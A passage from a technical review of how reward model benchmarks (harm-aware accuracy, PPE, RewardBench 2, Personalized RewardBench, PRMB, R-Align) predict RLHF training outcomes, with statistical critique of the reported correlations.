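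- The answers' features are unrelated, so a push on one answer doesn't directly raise or lower the weighted sum of another.

The theorem also applies only to certain starting policies. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad answers must start with a combined probability of 4% to 8%, which leaves at least 92% for the mediocre answer. The example above starts far outside these limits and still stalls, so the conditions are stricter than necessary. Shang and colleagues also saw the stall when they replaced exact gradients with sampled answers.

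If p is the best answer's starting probability, the theorem gives these limits on the time needed to reach a high average true reward:

time with the true reward ≥ a constant / p^(14/13)

time with the mediocre answer scored low ≤ another constant / p

As p shrinks, the first limit grows faster, so the gap between the two eventually exceeds any given length, though extremely slowly. For the rewards in the example and a target of 0.9, the constants are about 0.0002 and 200, and the first limit overtakes the second only when p is below about 10^(−78). The theorem proves that a wrong score can be faster, but the numerical example is better evidence that this happens at ordinary probabilities.

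The assumption of unrelated features matters most for language. If the features of the best and mediocre answers point in opposite directions, making one answer more likely makes the other less likely. The stall then lasts longer, and from some starting points it never ends. If the features are similar, learning the mediocre answer can help the policy learn the best one. If they are similar enough, giving the mediocre answer a low score can stop the policy from ever strongly preferring the best one.

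Among the five explanations of why ice floats, B ("ice is less dense than water") is mediocre but forms part of A, the best. Scoring B very low might therefore teach the policy to avoid A too. Developers can't easily tell in advance which case applies to two real answers, so the theory gives them little reason to mark down mediocre answers deliberately.

### Partial credit

Shang and colleagues tested a related choice on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They added two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and trained the model with GRPO, using a program to check whether each answer followed the instructions. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed. The other gave one point for following both and nothing otherwise, so mediocre answers, which followed only one, scored as low as the worst ones.

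In one test, every answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The policy was initially much more likely to follow one instruction than the other. With partial credit, it learned only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the policy was initially about as likely to follow one instruction as the other, both rewards tended to work.

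Unequal starting probabilities didn't always cause a stall. With some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both quickly under partial credit. For one of these pairs, the all-or-nothing reward failed, because a policy can't learn from fully correct answers if it almost never produces one.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts all these errors equally. Harm-aware accuracy excuses a misranked pair if the worse answer scores below the average for the policy's own answers to that prompt. A pair counts as correct if

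score of the worse answer < the larger of (score of the better answer, policy's average score)

If the test compares one better answer with several worse ones, every worse answer must meet this condition. The average has to come from the policy being trained, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy. Shang and colleagues estimate the average from ten sampled answers per prompt.

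The five-answer example has seven pairs with a true difference. The table compares four reward models, using the original starting probabilities. A tie counts as an error unless the rule exempts it.

| Reward model | Policy's average score | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true rewards | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Scores the mediocre answer −1 | −0.9 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
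| Scores one bad answer 0.9 | 0.285 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Scores the best answer −1 | −0.1 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The reward model that overrates a bad answer scores higher on ordinary accuracy than the one that underrates the mediocre answer. Harm-aware accuracy reverses this order, in line with the theory. But it also does not count three of the four errors in the last row, even though that reward model trains the policy to avoid the best answer.

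The new measure differs from ordinary accuracy only in ignoring some ranking errors, so it is never lower. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly therefore gets a perfect score even if it causes training to stall. The true rewards and the wrong scores that make training faster also both get a perfect score.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 published reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used RLOO on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, with four answers per prompt and a small KL penalty, and ran each combination three times. They rescaled the rewards in every batch to the same average and spread, so a reward model's overall scale made little difference. ArmoRM served as the gold reward.

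The published results for each reward model give the following rank correlations between accuracy and improvement. In the last two columns, improvement is how often a GPT judge preferred the trained policy's answer to the original policy's.

| Policy | Ordinary, gold reward | Harm-aware, gold reward | Ordinary, GPT judge | Harm-aware, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
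| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | −0.12 | about 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-2-1B, fine-tuned | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that harm-aware accuracy is usually the better predictor, but stress that its correlation with the gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The improvement is clear only for the smaller Llama policy. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does. The ordinary accuracies range only from 78% to 86%, and each is measured on 500 pairs, so its standard error is nearly two percentage points.

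The two measures are almost identical for Qwen. It is a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, so its own answers probably score so low that hardly any UltraFeedback answer scores below their average. For the larger Llama policy, more than half of some reward models' errors no longer count as errors under the new measure.

Regret here is the gold reward improvement a developer would lose by picking the most accurate of the 13 reward models instead of the one that produces the largest improvement, as a percentage of that largest improvement.

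| Policy | Pick by ordinary accuracy | Pick by harm-aware accuracy | Average for a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 26% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 18% | 0% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-1B, fine-tuned | 16% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 3% | 3% | 14% |

Ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the policy, so OffsetBias scores highest on it every time. GRM-Llama3.2-3B has the highest harm-aware accuracy for the first three policies. It was the best of the 13 reward models for both Llama policies but worse than an average pick for OLMo. The two zeros therefore come from one reward model doing well on two related policies, which is weak evidence for harm-aware accuracy.

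On the larger Llama policy, ordinary accuracy was an even worse predictor of the GPT judge's win rates. OffsetBias, the most accurate of the 13 reward models, produced the lowest win rate, at 65%, while the least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the highest, at 77%. Each win rate comes from a single training run.

Neither measure predicted the worst failure. The small reward model internlm2-1.8B ranked sixth in ordinary accuracy, but training with it lowered the smaller Llama policy's gold reward by 1.95, while each of the other 12 reward models raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. The GPT judge preferred the answers of the Llama policy trained with internlm2-1.8B less than 1% of the time. The same reward model also made Qwen worse but improved OLMo more than any of the others did, even though its harm-aware accuracy was 85% for both OLMo and the smaller Llama policy. Both measures score stored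 answers, so they can miss errors that matter only for the answers a policy learns to write during training.

The correlation also depends heavily on the choice of gold reward. Shang and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller Llama policy with a Skywork reward model as the gold standard. The published results give correlations of 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, far above the ceiling of 0.4 in the main test. But five of the 13 reward models tested belong to the same Skywork family as the gold model, and they produced the five largest improvements, so much of the correlation may reflect their similarity to the gold model. When Shang and colleagues kept ArmoRM as the gold standard and changed the training prompts to WildChat, a dataset of real user requests, the correlations were −0.27 and −0.15.

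Shang and colleagues tried giving more weight to pairs of answers that the policy is likely to produce, but this didn't consistently help. They suggest that rankings may carry too little information about the true reward for any such reweighting to work reliably. Better ranking can also go unused during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the better of two rewards ranked the answers within a group more accurately, but in many groups neither reward gave the policy much to learn from, so the more accurate ranking affected only a minority of updates.

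## Benchmarks checked against real training runs

*RewardBench* (2024) describes itself as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, but leaves open how well its scores predict the results of RLHF. Several later teams have checked their benchmarks against the answers or policies that the reward models produced.

Their results suggest that benchmark accuracy is a good guide for best-of-N and reliably identifies reward models too poor to train with. It is much less useful for choosing which good reward model to train with. Most of the tests include too few reward models to settle the question.

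### Human votes on nine trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two datasets. The human-preference set contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The set includes answers from 20 language models and votes from 6,120 people.

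The correctness set contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from the same language model. The team mostly dropped prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because such prompts are of little use for evaluating a reward model.

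PPE uses 12 metrics across 12 domains. It applies seven metrics to seven categories of human-preference data and the other five to the five correctness tests. Some metrics, such as accuracy, are based on individual answers. Others measure whether a reward model ranks the 20 language models correctly overall, or how its performance changes as it chooses from more answers.

To find out which metrics predict the result of training, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

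1. The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored them. Its top answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a randomly drawn place in its ranking became the rejected one.
3. The team trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO.
4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

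The team converted the votes into Arena Scores with the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a blog post about the benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists these scores alongside the reward models' results. The third column below is the rank correlation between a reward model's ordering of the 20 language models and the human ordering.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Ordering of 20 models | Arena Score of the policy |
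|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The starting policy scored 1178. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the last four policies are indistinguishable from it. The best policy leads the starting policy by 38 points, which on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale means winning about 55% of the votes between them.

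#### Which metrics predicted the votes

Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the Arena Score. The figures in the table give a Pearson correlation of 0.71, and Frick and colleagues report that their evaluations reach 0.77. Accuracy averaged over the five correctness tests correlates with the score at about 0.60, and accuracy on mathematics alone at about 0.75.

How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models predicted almost nothing about the results of training with it. The Skywork Gemma model ranked them best but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it was no better than the starting one. Each language model wrote about 1,600 of the answers in the human-preference set, so a reward model can misjudge many of them and still get the averages right, but training uses the individual judgements.

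A reward model that resisted length bias didn't necessarily produce a policy that people liked. In comparisons where people had preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron-4 also ranked it higher 63% of the time, more often than any other reward model, yet the policy trained with it had the lowest Arena Score. Voters' preference for longer answers may be part of the reason. A baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which seems to just pick the longer answer, matched 59.8% of the human preferences, more than three of the nine reward models did. When the team adjusted the Arena Scores for style, the correlations fell slightly for the human-preference metrics but not for the correctness metrics.

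Frick and colleagues also suggest judging a reward model by its weakest categories, because a policy can exploit any weakness during training. Giving more weight to the weakest categories raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. But InternLM2 7B scored correct programs above incorrect ones in only 44% of pairs, below chance, and still produced the third-best policy.

These comparisons between metrics are fragile. Seven metrics on seven categories and five metrics on five tests give 74 combinations. Even if none had a real connection with the votes, about four would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The correlation for overall accuracy also falls from 0.71 to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which came first and second on both accuracy and votes. Four members of the PPE team also worked on Athene, although the blind voting should have kept this from affecting the results.

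#### What DPO leaves out

The training method favours accuracy as a predictor. Each reward model only had to rank 16 answers, and DPO then treated every resulting pair alike. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 would have produced the same training data, so the experiment can't test whether the spread of scores matters, as Razin and colleagues argue it does for policy gradient methods.

Because DPO trains on fixed pairs, the policies also had little opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may have different requirements, and suggest that metrics based on choosing from many answers may be more useful where over-optimisation is a greater risk.

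### One correct answer among four

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, with both best-of-N and PPO. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them during training.

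Outside the ties domain, each prompt in RewardBench 2 has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct answer highest. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, but the format explains some of the drop. A reward model that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons would beat all three incorrect answers only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

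The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring red to green. Part of the mark depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best and worst correct ones. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this part measures how a reward model spaces its scores.

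For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result on those tests was 0.87. The 95% confidence interval is narrow (0.82 to 0.91) because there are so many reward models, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the team trained many similar ones on the same few datasets.

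The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. The team used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained on preferences. They had tried stronger models, but those got so many answers right that the choice among 16 mattered less, and results on the different tests stopped correlating. The 0.87 figure may therefore overstate how much the benchmark helps a developer improve a strong model.

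### When the reward model comes from another lineage

The PPO experiment started from the same Tulu model and used 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training prompts matched to PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
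| Tulu base, poor reward models included as controls | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and also performed best in best-of-N. But when Malik and colleagues used the highest-scoring one for PPO, it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. They conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They also found a smaller loss in performance when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

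Lineage here refers to later training as well as the base model, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same Llama base and differ only in how they were trained afterward. Reward models built on a more fully trained version of Tulu worked as well as those built on the starting policy.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters. They did find that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, so a Llama-based reward model may push the policy towards features of Llama's style that don't help it solve the tests. The scale of the scores may also explain the gap, because the original runs all used a KL penalty of 0.05, which restricts the policy more if the reward model's scores are close together. The gap remained when the team repeated the Llama runs with a penalty of 0.0325, but that change would compensate for only a modest difference in scale.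 Measuring how far each policy moved from its starting point would help to distinguish these explanations.

Other experiments suggest that a reward model can improve a policy without sharing its lineage, and that a shared lineage doesn't guarantee improvement. The PPE policies all started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, yet the InternLM2 7B reward model, from a different family, improved the policy while Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B model didn't. That experiment used DPO, so the effect of lineage might be specific to PPO. But Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, and the best of their four reward models for it was built on Llama. Their conclusion that the best reward model depends on the policy is therefore safer than a claim about lineage.

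The benchmark score was also little help in choosing among the nine well-matched reward models. Their scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues had also found, in 2024, that reward models of differing accuracy gave similar results with PPO.

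### How the range of reward models changes the correlation

A correlation describes a particular set of reward models, and adding a few bad ones can change it completely. The published scores from the PPO experiment give these Pearson correlations with RewardBench 2:

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the three poor ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
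| Only the nine good, well-matched ones | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

For PPO, leaving out three reward models that nobody would use changes a strong positive correlation into an equally strong negative one. The negative correlation comes mainly from the Llama-based reward models, which have high benchmark scores but produce weak policies. For best-of-N, the correlation stays positive in every row.

Even without a lineage effect, narrowing the range would lower a correlation. Suppose that the results follow a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and that the correlation is r. If we keep only reward models whose accuracies are k times as spread out, the correlation becomes

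k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

The trend contributes less to the differences between reward models when their accuracies are close together, while the scatter contributes as much as before.

Among the 12 well-matched reward models, including the three poor ones, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the PPO result is 0.88. The nine good ones have about 0.31 times the spread of all 12. The formula predicts a correlation of about 0.5 among these nine, but the observed correlation is −0.26. With only nine reward models, chance could explain much of this difference, but the small range of PPO results suggests that, in this setting, further gains in benchmark accuracy bring little benefit once a reward model is good enough.

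The same effect makes benchmarks seem to agree more than they do. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between the first RewardBench and PPE's human-preference accuracy over the 17 reward models. Without the three poor models, the correlation falls to 0.26, so a developer choosing among the others could get quite different rankings from the two benchmarks.

It may also help explain why Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and the votes on their nine policies. They had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which narrowed the range on that benchmark in particular. The wide range of label noise in the test by Wen and colleagues had the opposite effect. The negative correlation is a reason not to choose among RewardBench's top entries by score, but it doesn't show that the benchmark can't tell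 good reward models from bad ones.

The *Nemotron-Cascade* training runs described earlier support the same warning. Resistance to length gaming mattered more in those runs, and accuracy on stored pairs doesn't measure that resistance directly.

### What six reward models can show

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's known requirements and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. For meeting the user's requirements, the first kind averaged almost 5 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

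The most accurate reward models got about 75% of the pairs right without seeing the user's history. A language model given the actual requirements got about 98% right, so the task is solvable with that information.

They then used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct and to train the same policy with PPO. A larger language model judged whether the resulting answers met the user's requirements.

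| Reward model | Average accuracy | Place in best-of-N | Place in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 2 | 2 |

The reported Spearman correlations are 0.2571 for best-of-N and 0.3714 for PPO. For n items without ties, the formula is

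rho = 1 − 6 × D / (n × (n² − 1))

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two places. With six items, this becomes 1 − D/35, so every possible value is a multiple of 1/35. The two reported values are 9/35 and 13/35. Even if a paper leaves out the number of reward models, such fractions can reveal it.

Six reward models are too few to support the claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. A random ordering of the six would give a correlation of at least 0.2571 about a third of the time and at least 0.3714 about a quarter of the time. A correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

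A single reward model can also change the correlation greatly. InternLM2 1.8B was the least accurate by more than 11 percentage points but came second in both tests. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.70 for best-of-N and from 0.37 to 0.90 for PPO. There is no good reason to leave it out, since a useful benchmark should also account for a reward model that does well despite such low accuracy.

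#### More test pairs don't replace more reward models

Ma and colleagues defend the rankings as statistically robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, which makes each figure precise to about three percentage points. Several of the reward models in the table differ by less than that. Testing on more pairs would make the accuracy figures for these six reward models more precise, but it wouldn't show whether a seventh would follow the same pattern.

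The PPO results also vary greatly. The team trained without a KL penalty. With the Skywork 8B reward model, the policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, compared with about 0.14 on each before training. Repeating the training runs would show how much of the ranking is stable.

Ma and colleagues also report an NDCG of 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO, which look much stronger than the Spearman values. Their NDCG uses exponential gains, so the best of the six reward models has a gain of 63 and the second best only 31. Any ranking that puts the best model first therefore scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The benchmark ranked the best model first, which is what a developer wants most, but a random ranking would do so one time in six.

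The threshold for significance, which was about 0.56 for the 13 reward models in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, falls as the number of reward models grows:

| Test | Reward models | Correlation | Needed to pass the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench, best-of-N | 6 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Personalized RewardBench, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| PPE accuracy, DPO | 9 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

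An estimate can pass the test and still be very imprecise. The 95% interval for PPE's correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.08 to 0.93.

Accuracy may still be useful even if it fails the test. If the true correlation is 0.6, close to what Wen and colleagues found for PPO, a study would need about 20 reward models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and a study with six would usually miss it. Showing that one benchmark predicts better than another takes many more reward models, because the difference between two correlations is usually smaller than either of them.

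### Counselling answers that resemble the reference

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of counselling. The benchmark has about 13,900 prompts from 118 cases of six sessions each. The chosen answer is the counsellor's original reply, from a real or simulated session. Language models wrote the rejected answers and were instructed to include subtle faults, such as judging the client or failing to listen. Three licensed therapists reviewed 200 pairs, and their majority choice matched the label in 96%.

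Half of the prompts have one rejected answer and the other half have four. Accuracy is much lower with four, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that pairwise tests may overestimate how well reward models understand counselling. But ranking the chosen answer above four others is harder than ranking it above one. The best reward model overall was 86% accurate with one rejected answer, so it would rank the chosen answer above all four 56% of the time if the comparisons were independent. It did so 67% of the time.

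For the downstream test, four language models each wrote 16 answers to new prompts, and each reward model picked one. Zhou and colleagues scored the picks by their BERTScore similarity to the counsellor's reply. These scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with the benchmark and 0.633 with RewardBench 2. The reported p-values, 0.036 and 0.067, imply that the test used nine reward models, which matches the number of scalar reward models in the main results.

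The p-values don't show that the specialised benchmark predicts better, even though the first is below 5% and the second is above it. The two correlations differ by 0.067. With nine reward models, swapping two neighbours in a benchmark's ranking can change its correlation by that much, if those two models finished four places apart in the downstream test.

The outcome measure is a larger problem. A reward model scores well on the benchmark by preferring the counsellor's reply, and BERTScore then measures how similar the selected answers are to that reply. A model that only detects the counsellor's style could do well on both, even if it can't identify what helps a client. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore captures surface similarity and doesn't fully reflect whether an answer is therapeutically appropriate. Having the therapists compare the selected answers would be a much stronger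 test.

They didn't train a policy, although they present the benchmark as a way to check reward models used in training counselling systems. The reward model they ranked first came from Malik and colleagues. It shares its base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its mixture of training data with the two reward models that improved the Tulu policy by only 0.4 and 1.7 points under PPO.

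## Reward models that must give the right reason

An ordinary reward model returns a number without a reason. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes a comparison of them and then names the better one. Developers can therefore check its reason as well as its verdict, and the reason can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that they froze during a presentation. Answer A sympathises and lists three ways to recover, while answer B explains the biology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers A, but its stated reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan. If it really judges by the bullets, it will prefer B whenever B has them and A doesn't. A policy trained on its preferences may then learn to write lists instead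 of showing sympathy.

Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning of several models. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. But on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers and wrote their reasons, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model.

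### How R-Align checks the reason

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately with two generative reward models of similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B (74.1%) and RRM-32B (74.7%). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on other tests. The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often reached its verdicts for bad reasons, and they developed a way to measure this.

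Each pair of answers needs a reference explanation, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes. For HelpSteer3, it merges the comments of several human judges. The other two datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE's human-preference set, have only labels, so Gemini receives the right verdict and has to justify it. Gemini then checks the reward model's explanation in three steps:

1. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error or a missed instruction.
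2. It looks for those factors in the reward model's explanation. Vague praise such as "more detailed" doesn't count.
3. It passes or fails the explanation.

Lai and colleagues calculate three measures from the results:

label accuracy = right verdicts / all pairs

spurious correctness = right verdicts with a failed explanation / right verdicts

F-Score = right verdicts with a passed explanation / all pairs

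The F-Score therefore equals label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). Qwen3-14B judges 741 out of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, but 40% of those verdicts fail the check, so its F-Score is 44.5%. RRM-32B judges 747 correctly, but 59% of those verdicts fail, so its F-Score is 30.6%.

R-Align also uses the check to train the reward model. Developers usually train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the explanation passes the check. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, does the checking during training because Gemini would cost too much.

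Lai and colleagues then used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy received a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred its answer to a stored answer from another model, and −1 otherwise. This reward depends on the verdict, not the explanation, so R-Align can help only by improving the verdicts. The last column of the table below shows the policy's average score on eight tests, which was 53.9 before training.

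| Reward model | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | F-Score, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

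Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its label accuracy but lowered its F-Score. R-Align raised both, and policies trained with it beat those from verdict-only training by 2.1 and 2.3 points. This comparison is the best evidence for the method because the starting models, data and settings were the same. But the policy trained with the smaller R-Align model had its score fall from 32.0 to 26.9 on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

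### Does the F-Score predict better?

On HelpSteer3, the Pearson correlation with the policies' averages was only 0.366 for label accuracy, but 0.947 for the F-Score. These figures cover the six reward models in the table and RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues trained four of these seven models themselves. They don't list an average for RRM-32B's policy, but five of their six published correlations imply that it was about 54.8.

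We can use the table to recalculate the correlations without RRM-32B:

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, all seven | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| F-Score, all seven | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| F-Score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference between the two measures comes from one reward model, RRM-32B, and less from the narrow range of label accuracy (73% to 76%). Leaving out RRM-32B more than doubles the correlation on HelpSteer3 but doesn't widen the range, because the model is near the middle of it. If the range were twice as wide and the scatter stayed the same, the correlation for all seven models would rise from 0.37 to about 0.62.

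The F-Score still has the higher correlation without RRM-32B, but much of its lead comes from the two R-Align models, which Lai and colleagues trained to pass this kind of check, using references from the same source as the test. When those two are also removed, label accuracy has the higher correlation on HelpSteer3, at 0.90 compared with 0.45 for the F-Score, but the four remaining reward models are far too few to establish either figure. Even with all seven, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.68 to 0.99 for the F-Score and −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy.

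The F-Score correctly identified RRM-32B as the worst of the seven, which label accuracy did not. It is therefore promising as a way to detect bad reward models, but there is little evidence that it can rank good ones.

### How reliable is the check?

To test the checker, Lai and colleagues had people judge 53 of Qwen3-14B's explanations against the references. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.904 when the human judgements were taken as correct. This is good agreement, but the test covered only one reward model and one dataset.

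The reference seems to matter a lot. In a similar test on 49 critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly on its own and 92% when it compared each critique's main arguments with a human critique. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%.

The measured rate of bad reasons also depends on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on HelpSteer3 was 26% in that study but 12.4% in R-Align, which used a different checker and different references. In R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F-Score of all the models tested on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, but it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the references and did the checking. The references may also be unreliable because they were written to justify a known label, and GPT-3 could already write convincing explanations for answers it hadn't given.

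A good explanation may also differ from the reference. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is rare in practice because the strongest models usually pass. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Judging the Justification*, and add that an explanation can resemble the reference while making unsupported claims. Their method checks, without a reference, whether the answers support each claim, whether the explanation covers the important differences, and whether the verdict follows from the explanation.

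They also tested the smaller R-Align model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where it scored 72.8% and 48.6%. A Qwen3-8B model that they had trained on verdicts alone scored 73.5% and 48.3%. R-Align's advantage doesn't appear on these benchmarks, but the two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking reasons.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of people's reasons a model also gives. It splits each human explanation into separate points and matches them with the model's five main reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar label accuracy, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the points. In one case, both chose the better set of short advertisements. o3 noticed that the other set broke the 100-character limit, while o3-mini praised the use of emoji. The best of the 19 models matched only about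 40% of the points. Two different checking models gave nearly identical scores (R² = 0.983), though they could share the same errors.

### Training on people's critiques

R-Align gives no reward for a right verdict with a bad explanation. The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives partial credit:

- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict
- 1 + λ for a right verdict with a critique that matches the human one, where λ is between 0 and 1

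GPT-5 mini lists the key arguments in each critique, pairs those that agree, and calculates an F1 score. The critiques match if the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose the human critique has two key arguments and the model's has three. If one argument matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the model's critique fails. If two match, F1 is 0.8 and it passes.

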